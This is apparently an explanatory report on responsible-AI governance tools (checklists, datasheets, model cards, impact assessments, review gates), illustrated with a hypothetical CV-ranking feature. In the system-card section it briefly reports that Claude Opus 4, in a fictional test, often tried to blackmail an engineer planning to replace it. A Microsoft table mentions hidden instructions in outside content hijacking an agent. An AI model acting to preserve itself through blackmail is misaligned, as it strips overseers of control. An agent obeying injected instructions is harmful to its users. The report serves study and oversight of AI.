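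The main difficulty was working out who was responsible for the list. Participants expected product managers to adapt it, but did not know who should decide whether an item was complete or whether a project could continue after a bad result. Several wanted an approver, though most said their organisation had nobody with enough expertise. One participant, who advised client companies, said that executives cared about responsible AI while middle managers wanted the best performance figures. In such a company, an engineer who ticks "revise the system" may not get the time to do it.

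A team that builds on another company's model may also start partway through the six stages. It could still use the list, but would have to decide which items are its supplier's responsibility.

### What surgical checklists show

Supporters of AI checklists often cite surgery, where researchers have measured what happens to patients. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 studied afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

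Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures.

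| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals worldwide: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have saved some lives but almost certainly did not halve deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption, and three had significantly more.

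Differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap. Ontario's patients faced a lower risk to begin with, and 61% of their procedures did not require a hospital stay. Both studies compared periods before and after adoption without a control group, so other changes at the eight hospitals may have exaggerated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety system had matched the original gains. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also had a special programme for introducing the list, so having some form of training was evidently not enough.

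Another possibility is that surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted those figures in an editorial published with the study and summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If Leape was right, the study mostly measured the effect of hospitals reporting that they used the checklist, whether or not they did.

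Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies, including an American one in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but deaths did not change significantly. In a stronger test, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A surgical checklist can therefore reach the fifth rung of the ladder, but mandating one does not guarantee that it will.

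The good results from surgical checklists are a weak reason to expect the same from an AI checklist. Surgeons repeat similar operations many times, their checklist contains known precautions such as confirming the patient's identity, and researchers can count complications within 30 days. A software team may build a CV-ranking feature only once, without agreeing on what fairness requires. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer comparison, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

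Ontario's experience is easier to apply to AI. An AI company whose teams report completing 99% of their checklists has learned very little about its products. It would learn more by picking a few projects at random and comparing each ticked item with the project's tests, design changes and meeting notes.

Airline checklists have had similar problems. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote them, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to duplicate other checks, or ran several together, and sometimes missed a critical action. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the list was only the "outer shell" of the problem. They recommended adapting the checklist to the airline's procedures and having one pilot read each item aloud while the other confirms it. In the same way, a software team could have an engineer from another project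 read out the items and ask to see the evidence.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

An electronics manufacturer supplies each component with a datasheet that describes its operating limits and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for the data that engineers use to train and test models. The creators of a dataset answer questions in seven groups:

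- Motivation: who created the dataset, and why?
- Composition: what does each record represent, and what is missing?
- Collection: how did the creators get the data, and did the people in it consent?
- Cleaning and labelling: what did they remove or change, and who assigned the labels?
- Uses: what has the dataset been used for, and what should nobody use it for?
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what terms?
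- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how can users reach them?

For the CV feature, the answers on composition might show that 70% of past hires were men. The answers on labelling might show that "good candidate" meant anyone an employer had hired, whether or not they did the job well. An engineer could find out both facts without a datasheet, but she would have to think to ask.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a document, usually a page or two in their proposal, that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A card for the CV model might look like this, with invented details.

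| Section | Entry for the CV model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3, released in May by the ranking team, with a contact address |
| Intended use | Helping recruiters to order CVs for office jobs; not for rejecting anyone automatically |
| Factors | Sex, age and career breaks; not tested for ethnicity or disability |
| Metrics | Share of applicants shortlisted, and share of qualified applicants shortlisted |
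| Evaluation data | 2,000 CVs in English, half from men and half from women |
| Training data | Hiring decisions by 40 employers over six years |
| Quantitative analyses | Shortlisted: 12% of men, 8% of women, 5% of women over 50. Of the qualified: 80% of men and 80% of women |
| Ethical considerations | Past employers may have undervalued women and older applicants |
| Caveats and recommendations | Compare shortlisting rates for each vacancy; do not use for CVs in other languages |

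An employer who reads this card can see the gap between men and women. The average for all women doesn't show that the rate is lower for women over 50, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting combinations of characteristics as well as single ones.

AI laboratories now publish longer documents called system cards with many of their major models. A system card covers the whole product, including filters and other safeguards around the model. It usually describes tests for dangerous abilities, the findings of red-teaming and the company's reasons for releasing the system. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long. It reports that, in a test using a fictional scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer planned to replace it.

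This is much more information than a short model card contains, and some of it is unflattering. But system cards seldom cover what a company building on the model most needs to know. The CV team could read all 120 pages and still not know whether the model ranks CVs fairly, so the team would have to test that itself.

### Reading a datasheet and writing one

The best evidence that datasheets help people notice problems comes from a 2021 study by Karen Boyd. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task involving a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. These engineers opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one.

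This puts datasheets on the third rung of the evidence ladder, though the evidence comes from only one small study. As in the sticky-story experiment, participants may have been more careful than they would be at work because a researcher was present.

Boyd's participants read a completed datasheet, whereas Amy Heger and colleagues studied how people write dataset documentation. In their 2022 study, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered documentation questions about datasets they knew. The participants did not connect the questions with the harms that had motivated asking them. They also found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. A data scientist asked how she collected a set of CVs might name the database they came from without mentioning that it left out people who had applied on paper.

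The two results are compatible. Boyd's participants benefited from a datasheet that already contained useful information, and Heger's study suggests that ordinary teams would often leave such information out. Datasheets also largely benefit engineers on other teams rather than the people who write them. Berman and colleagues cite Chang and Custis's finding that a company's structure and incentives can prevent it from using documentation templates effectively.

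Heger's participants wanted to automate the work wherever possible, whereas Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating the process because they wanted people to reflect as they wrote. Each position makes sense for different parts of a document. Software can count the women in a dataset more reliably than an engineer can, but it cannot decide whether it is fair to learn from the past six years of hiring decisions. An engineer who accepts a generated answer to that question skips the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

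Reusing earlier documentation carries a similar risk. The 2024 checklist study describes a team that modified a template called a Data Card to document one dataset, then reused the modified version for another dataset that seemed similar. As a result, the team left out sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the new data.

### What model cards leave out

Much larger studies have examined what developers actually publish. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in some sections far more often than others:

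| Section of the card | Share of cards with the section filled in |
|---|---|
| Training | About 74% |
| Limitations | About 17% |
| Evaluation | About 15% |
| Environmental impact | About 2% |

An engineer choosing a model for the CV feature would therefore usually learn how its developers trained it, but seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Many of the models on the site are experiments that nobody will put into a product, so the figures probably understate the care companies take with their own releases. Even so, many developers have adopted the format without its most important contents, which looks like the first rung of the ladder.

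Liang's team also ran an intervention in which it wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found a moderate rise in their weekly downloads afterwards. That gives developers a selfish reason to write good cards, which may be more persuasive than an ethical one. The rise in downloads does not show that anybody used the models more responsibly, because an engineer may download a model for its card's clear instructions and never read the section on limitations.

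Dataset cards follow the same pattern. Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 7,433 of them on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every recommended section, compared with 8% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Developers wrote least in the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact and bias. The figures do not show that good cards made the datasets popular, because popular projects may have more people to write documentation.

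When developers do write about ethics, what they write may not help much. In 2024, Haoyu Gao and colleagues searched 2,347 documents about open-source models and analysed the 265 that discussed ethical issues. Most of the ethical content described a problem or restricted how people could use the model. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, adds that the advice on reducing harms was often not actionable enough. A typical warning might read "this model may be biased", but the CV team would need to know which groups the developers had tested, how large the gaps were and what had reduced them.

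Recent figures for large companies are also discouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores major AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had revised their criteria, so the fall does not reflect changes in behaviour alone. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which shows that low scores are partly a choice. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found that only four of the 30 AI agents it covered had their own system card.

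Studies of practitioners give a better impression than counts of public documents, perhaps because interviews cover internal documents. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023 documentation was often missing, partly because companies did not reward it. More recent studies describe teams with standard procedures for documentation, and in some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Practitioners in the recent studies also complain that nobody clearly owns the documents and that models change faster than people can update them. If the CV team retrains its model every week, a model card written in May could describe a model that is no longer in use in June.

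### Box-ticking or a record for later?

Some practitioners worry that documentation turns into a compliance exercise. Performance targets could make this worse, because managers can count completed cards much more easily than they can judge their quality. The evidence so far supports the worry, since none of these studies of checklists or documentation shows a product that changed because of the practice. None therefore reaches the fourth rung.

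A record can matter later even if it changed nothing when the team wrote it. Suppose a woman over 50 complains that the CV feature never shortlists people like her. If the model card includes the 5% rate for older women, an investigator can see that the company knew about it and released the feature anyway. If the card has no figure for older women, the company has to explain why it did not check. Without a card, the investigator depends on what engineers remember.

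Once people expect model cards, they can also notice when one is late or missing. Google gave the public access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google said it had kept them. The dispute was possible because people had come to expect a card with each release.

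This defence of documentation holds only if somebody outside the team reads the record and can act on it, and nobody is assigned to do that for most voluntary model cards. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card, when they release a new model. The largest developers face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The law is unlikely to cover a company that sells a CV-ranking feature.

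Accountability also gives companies a reason to write less. A lawyer at the CV company might advise the team to delete the 5% figure, since it could become evidence in a discrimination case. The company could make the deletion harder by having its test software write each group's results straight into the card and allowing changes only through a pull request. GitHub would then keep a record of anyone who removed the figure.

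## How do impact assessments find harms before a system is built?

A model card describes a model that already exists. An impact assessment starts earlier, when the team has only a plan and can still change it cheaply. Bernd Stahl and colleagues counted 38 methods for assessing the impact of AI by 2021. They differ in detail, but the procedure usually runs like this:

1. Describe what the system is for, who will operate it and where.
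2. List everyone it affects, including people who will never use it.
3. Imagine the intended uses, the likely misuses and the ways the system could fail, and write down what each would do to the people on the list.
4. Rate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is.
5. Choose a mitigation for each serious harm, or change or drop the plan.
6. Name a person who is responsible for each mitigation, and a date.
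7. Repeat the exercise when the product, its users or its data change.

### A short assessment of the CV feature

The purpose of the CV feature is to help recruiters decide which applications for office jobs to read first. Recruiters would use it, but it would mostly affect applicants. A first assessment might contain these four harms, with invented ratings:

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Mitigation | Owner |
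|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks down career breaks, which hurts carers and people who have been ill | High | High | Remove the length of gaps from the inputs and compare paired CVs | Data scientist |
| Recruiters never open a CV below the top tenth | High | High | Mix some lower-ranked CVs into every shortlist | Designer |
| An employer uses the ranking for nursing jobs, which the model has not learned about | High | Medium | Accept only vacancies for office jobs | Product manager |
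| Applicants hide text in their CVs to raise their scores | Medium | Medium | Delete invisible text before scoring | Software engineer |

A fairness test on the model could catch the first harm but would probably miss the second, which comes from the recruiter's screen. The designer can deal with that harm easily while the screen is still a sketch. It could be harder after a year of sales if employers have cut their recruitment staff because they expect a short list.

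The ratings are guesses, and "likelihood" can mean either the chance that a fault affects a particular person or the chance that it affects anyone. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 1,000, and employers put 200,000 CVs a year through the feature. Any particular applicant will probably escape the fault, but it will affect about 200 people a year. A team that hasn't agreed on which meaning to use could rate this fault as either unlikely or almost certain.

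### Microsoft's written answers

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires an assessment of every AI system early in development, typically while the team is defining the product vision and requirements. The team fills in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). For each intended use, it explains why the system suits the purpose and lists the stakeholders, with the benefits and harms for each. It also picks one of five descriptions of the role people will play, which range from people only responding to alerts to the system doing nothing until a person approves.

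The team then describes predictable failures and misuse and checks whether the system meets any of three "Sensitive Use triggers". The CV feature would meet the first, which covers systems that could affect a person's access to employment.

The template has no scale for rating a harm's severity or likelihood. Its summary table has columns for each harm, the relevant goal in the Standard and initial ideas for a mitigation, but no column for an owner. When the CV team marks a goal as applicable, it must carry out that goal's requirements, which for the goal on allocating opportunities include the fairness evaluation. The product manager must at least verify that the assessment is complete. The team must update the assessment every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

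Engineers may still not learn of a harm listed in a summary table. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form for engineering projects, is meant to prevent this by producing backlog items from the assessment. It also warns that the assessment cannot certify that a system is safe or fair.

### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, then determines which of four impact levels the project is assigned.

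The level determines what the department must do. The main duties in the 2023 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, were these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
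| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department wants to rank applicants for a training grant, much as the CV feature ranks job applicants, and its answers add up to 90 of 169 risk points. That score of 53% puts the project at Level III, so an official must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (81%), its score is cut by 15% to 76.5 points, or 45%. The project drops to Level II, and software may decide alone. With 61 mitigation points (79%), the department would get no deduction, and an official would still have to make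 each final decision.

Unlike most ethical guidance, the score gives engineers a definite consequence for each answer. But adding up points can hide a severe harm. The questions about impact carry at most 52 points and the single question about the type of decision carries 8. A system with the worst possible answers to all of these and no points elsewhere would score 60/169, or 36%, which the tool classes as "moderate impact".

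The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it rewards ignorance on questions about risk, where a department that has never checked for a problem can score lower than one that checked and found it.

Expert review can correct some of this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should first check the answers against the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that require a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. But Level I projects don't get this review, so a department that wrongly scores a project at Level I may never learn of the mistake.

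Departments also had no clear way to tell when their work was complete. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. For example, the directive required departments to test for unintended bias but did not specify how much bias was too much.

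### An international standard

ISO/IEC 42005, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is voluntary guidance on impact assessments for any organisation. It covers when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result and how to monitor it afterwards. It also covers what to document, including intended and unintended uses, data quality, affected people, foreseeable misuse and measures against harm.

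Much of the content overlaps with Microsoft's template, including sensitive uses, restricted uses and the complexity of the setting in which people will use the system. A company that has completed one would have much of the material for the other. The main differences lie in who decides how serious a harm is and what follows:

| | Microsoft | Canada | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Microsoft's product teams | Federal departments | Any organisation that chooses to |
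| How it grades impact | Triggers, with no score | Points and four levels | Scales that the organisation sets |
| What follows | Requirements of each applicable goal | Duties for the project's level | Whatever the organisation decides |

The CV company could use the ISO standard to design its process and, like Canada, decide in advance what an assessment's findings will require. For instance, it might decide that any product affecting access to work needs a fairness test and an appeal route, whatever its total score. Someone who wanted to release the product quickly could then not avoid these requirements by choosing answers that lower the score.

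### What the EU asks, and of whom

The EU AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work), but not the companies that build the system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, as reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

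Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk under the Act. A public hospital that bought the CV feature would therefore have to assess it, but an ordinary private employer would not. The engineers who built the feature would mostly encounter this duty through their customers' questions. The hospital must consider the information its supplier provides, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the supplier has already made.

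The deployer must send the completed form to a national regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission invited comments on a draft form until 15 January 2027 and asked deployers to try it on one of their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

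Deployers will probably need help assessing risks to fundamental rights. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess these risks systematically (FRA, 2025).

A European Commission method for EU-funded researchers avoids the main weakness of Canada's total. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A serious risk of discrimination in the CV feature would therefore stay visible even if the risks to privacy and free expression were small. The drawback is that people must still decide how to act on a mixture of high and low ratings.

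### Methods from safety engineering

All these forms contain a question about what could go wrong, but a team with no experience of harm may have little to write. Safety engineers in aviation and other industries have more systematic ways to answer it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military developed in the 1940s, works through a system one part or step at a time. For each, engineers list how it could fail, what would happen and why. They usually rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three numbers and deal with the highest products first. For the CV feature, two rows might read:

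| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Software misreads CVs with two columns | Half the applicant's work history disappears | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Score the CV | Server stops responding | Recruiter waits an hour | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The detection rating is useful because software teams tend to fix the faults that users report. Recruiters would complain about the server within minutes, but the applicant with the missing work history would hear nothing and so have nothing to report. The product of the three ratings can mislead in the same way as Canada's total, because a catastrophic failure rated 10 × 2 × 3 gets the same 60 points as a minor one rated 3 × 10 × 2.

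System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better at finding harms that occur when every part works as intended. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For each control action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was harmful, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

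In the CV example, the recruiter controls who gets an interview. The recruiter might never overrule the ranking, overrule it only to favour people from a particular university, read it before all the applications are in, or stop after the first page. The drawing would also show where feedback is missing. Recruiters learn how the people they interviewed turned out but hear nothing more about the people they rejected, so they cannot discover that the system ranks good applicants too low.

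In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks and showed them FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give this work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning companies. The practitioners were giving their first reactions and had not used the methods on their own products.

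In a second study that year, Rismani and others themselves applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems. They found social and ethical risks in data preparation, in how models worked together and in how people used the product. These findings support looking beyond the model, although experienced researchers may have found more risks than an ordinary team would.

### Warnings while an engineer writes a prompt

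An engineer can now build a working prototype in minutes by writing a prompt (an instruction in ordinary language) for an existing language model, but a full safety analysis takes days. Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) designed Farsight to help engineers identify possible harms while they write the prompt. Farsight compares the prompt with news reports of past AI incidents and displays the most relevant ones. A language model also suggests possible uses, the people each use could affect and the harms they might suffer. The engineer can expand, edit or delete these suggestions.

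If an engineer on the CV team typed "rank these applicants by how well they fit the job", Farsight might show reports of biased hiring software. It might then suggest that a manager could use the same prompt to choose whom to make redundant.

The researchers designed Farsight with 10 people who built prototypes with prompts, and tested it with 42. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms on their own, and they found it more useful and usable than existing guidance. They also said it made them think more about end users and about harms beyond the immediate ones. This is good evidence that Farsight helps people notice problems, which is the third rung of the ladder. The study did not follow the prototypes into products, so it doesn't show whether participants would have built anything differently.

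### A report for engineers and compliance staff

Compliance staff also read assessments, because they need to show that a product meets the law. A form that suits them may be of little use to the people who build the product, so Edyta Bogucka and colleagues (2024) designed a report template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They based it on the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. They wanted reports to cover a system's real uses, because existing ones often focused on a single aspect such as privacy.

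The researchers tried the template by producing a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from the company and five compliance experts judged that the report contained the information they needed. Participants could imagine using the template during design as well as for compliance before release.

The template is on the second rung of the evidence ladder because people found it useful, but they judged a completed report on one product. As with datasheets, writing a good report may be much harder than appreciating one, especially for a team that doesn't know the three frameworks as well as the researchers do.

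### Assessments that language models draft

Research from 2025 suggests that language models can supply useful material for an impact assessment, though a team that regards assessment as paperwork may be tempted to have a model fill in the whole template. Pooja Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, which drafts a report on an AI model's risks by drawing on about 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard model cards. In a larger study with developers, designers and media professionals, the reports led participants to choose a model for a particular task more carefully.

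The quality of the drafting matters. In the sticky-story experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a language model wrote both kinds of story, but participants found many more harms with the carefully designed ones. In both that experiment and the Farsight study, people still had to decide which harms mattered. Neither study compared a complete assessment by a language model with one by a human team.

Public bodies are automating parts of the paperwork too. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) examined how the EU's new assessment overlaps with the data protection assessments organisations already carry out, so that software could reuse their answers. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop program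 that rates four risk indicators for each right an AI system affects. The Commission plans to offer its own form as an automated online tool. Such software should save time, but its release is not evidence that it improves assessments.

A fluent draft also makes it harder for a reviewer to tell whether anyone has thought about the system. The CV team could reduce this problem by writing its own list of harms first, then asking a language model what the list is missing. The reviewer could compare the two lists and ask the team why it rejected any of the model's suggestions. The team should still talk to applicants, because a model that has learned from published incidents will be weakest on harms that nobody has reported.

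### Who defines the harm, and who must act?

In an influential criticism, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues (2021) distinguished the harms people experience from the "impacts" an assessment records. Whoever designs the assessment decides which harms count as impacts, and may choose those that are easy to measure or convenient to fix. The CV company might record a four-point gap in shortlisting rates but leave out what it is like to receive 50 rejections without an explanation. Berman and colleagues summarise Metcalf's group as warning that companies can co-opt the assessments to further their own interests.

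The usual remedy is to involve the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, includes a part on participation. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a stronger version for a national collection of medical images. Developers seeking access would have to discuss their project with patients in a workshop, and a committee would consider the resulting assessment before deciding whether to grant access. The CV company could pay rejected applicants to review its list of harms, though it would still decide what to do with their comments.

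Timing is a second problem. By the time a team assesses the CV feature, management may already have promised it to customers. An EU deployer assesses a product that another company has already built, so it can refuse to buy the product or change how its staff use it, but it usually cannot redesign the model. Assessing earlier is difficult because, as the technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Canada addresses this by requiring one assessment at the start of the design phase and another before the system goes into use, which seems sensible if the second can still delay the launch.

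Finally, a company can describe a harm accurately and go ahead anyway. Federal agencies can do the same under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to study the effects of major projects. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Article 27 of the AI Act likewise requires deployers to describe the risks and notify a regulator but does not forbid them to proceed. Canada's directive goes further at its upper levels by requiring a person to make the final decision.

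In a 2021 article, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst partly defended impact assessments. He wrote that they have two aims, to make companies consider harms early and to create records that regulators can learn from. He expected the profit motive and the fear of liability to undermine the first aim, but thought the second could still justify requiring assessments. That defence depends on companies keeping honest records and letting regulators see them. It also does little for applicants who are harmed before regulators have learned from those records.

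### Projects that changed or stopped

Published evidence that assessments change people's views is easier to find than evidence that they change products. In a 2023 classroom study, Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari asked 38 students to play roles such as product manager and complete one of three existing assessments for an imaginary generative AI system. They found preliminary evidence that the exercise influenced students' views of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility. The students also doubted whether the forms would help them foresee and prevent harm in practice. Because the system was imaginary, the study could not test whether assessments change products.

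In one documented product change, Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire features of its facial analysis service meant to infer emotions, as part of bringing the service into line with its Responsible AI Standard. The template's question about whether a system is fit for its purpose applies to such features, because scientists disagree about whether faces reliably reveal emotions. But Microsoft had also consulted outside experts, and critics had attacked the technology for years, so nobody can credit the change to the assessment alone.

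More cases may be found in Canada, where departments must publish their assessment results. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that users of the assessment include the employment and transport departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but this shows only adoption. Departments publish the second assessment as the final result, so a project abandoned after the first may leave no public trace. Reviewers' recommendations are only slightly easier to track, since the government encourages but does not require departments to publish their responses.

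If departments published both assessments, researchers could see which risks neither one covered and check whether a department had changed the system or only its answers in the assessments. A list of abandoned projects, with the reasons for abandoning them, would also help.

Evidence about harm to the public would have to come from systems in use. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrule the software, and use those records to correct problems. For the training grant, such records could show whether complaints came from applicants in groups that the assessment had missed.

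## Can a review gate change or stop a release?

A company can complete an honest impact assessment and release the product anyway. Review gates are meant to prevent this by requiring a person or board to approve a project before it can pass a certain point in development. The reviewers can hold up a release until the team has dealt with their concerns. Microsoft, Google and IBM all describe such gates, but they publish far more about how the gates work than about what the gates have stopped.

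### How a gate works

Suppose the company with the CV feature decides that any product affecting people's access to work needs approval. That rule is the trigger. The reviewers are a lawyer, a data scientist from another team and a former recruiter. They read the impact assessment and the fairness results, and they try the recruiter's screen for themselves. They can then give one of five verdicts:

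- approve the feature;
- approve it on conditions, such as mixing some lower-ranked CVs into every shortlist;
- allow a limited release, to two employers for three months;
- send it back until the team has compared the results for older women;
- refuse it.

Only the chief executive can overrule them, and only in writing.

How much power such a board has depends on small details. If the team itself judges whether the trigger applies, it can describe the ranking as a "search tool" and avoid review. Reviewers who see only the team's summary will miss whatever the team missed. If silence counts as approval after ten days, any submission that a busy board doesn't get to in that time is approved unread.

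A review gate also needs a technical means of enforcement. A release system can block a product that lacks approval, just as GitHub can block a merge. Without such a block, a team can bypass the reviewers. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

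### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of review before release. The first covers generative AI products and features in general. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 of these between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. In 2024 they submitted just over half as many, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

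To cope with the volume, Microsoft now asks employees a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign each product its requirements. The company has added quality checks to this step. It needs them because a wrong answer could leave a risky product with requirements that are too light.

The second review, Sensitive Uses, covers systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. The CV feature would qualify because it could seriously affect someone's life opportunities. The reviewers come from fields such as engineering, law, social science and user research, and can consult a wider panel of specialists. The reviewers often set requirements beyond those in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The programme has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than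 450 in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft's two reports describe several products that went through Sensitive Uses review:

| Product | A risk the review considered | What the team built |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report | The draft mentions a finding that is not in the report | The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters the patient's record |
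| Copilot Voice, a spoken chat service | The system imitates a real person's voice | Software blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings | Hidden instructions in outside content take control of the agent | The agent flags suspected attacks and needs the user's permission to send or change anything |
| Copilot Health, which answers medical questions | The system answers without knowing an important symptom | It asks follow-up questions, and Microsoft first opened it only to selected adults in the United States |

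Smart Impression is the best evidence that the gate affects products, because Microsoft says the team added its safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. That would put the practice on the fourth rung of the evidence ladder. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and a team building software for radiologists might well have asked for a radiologist's approval anyway.

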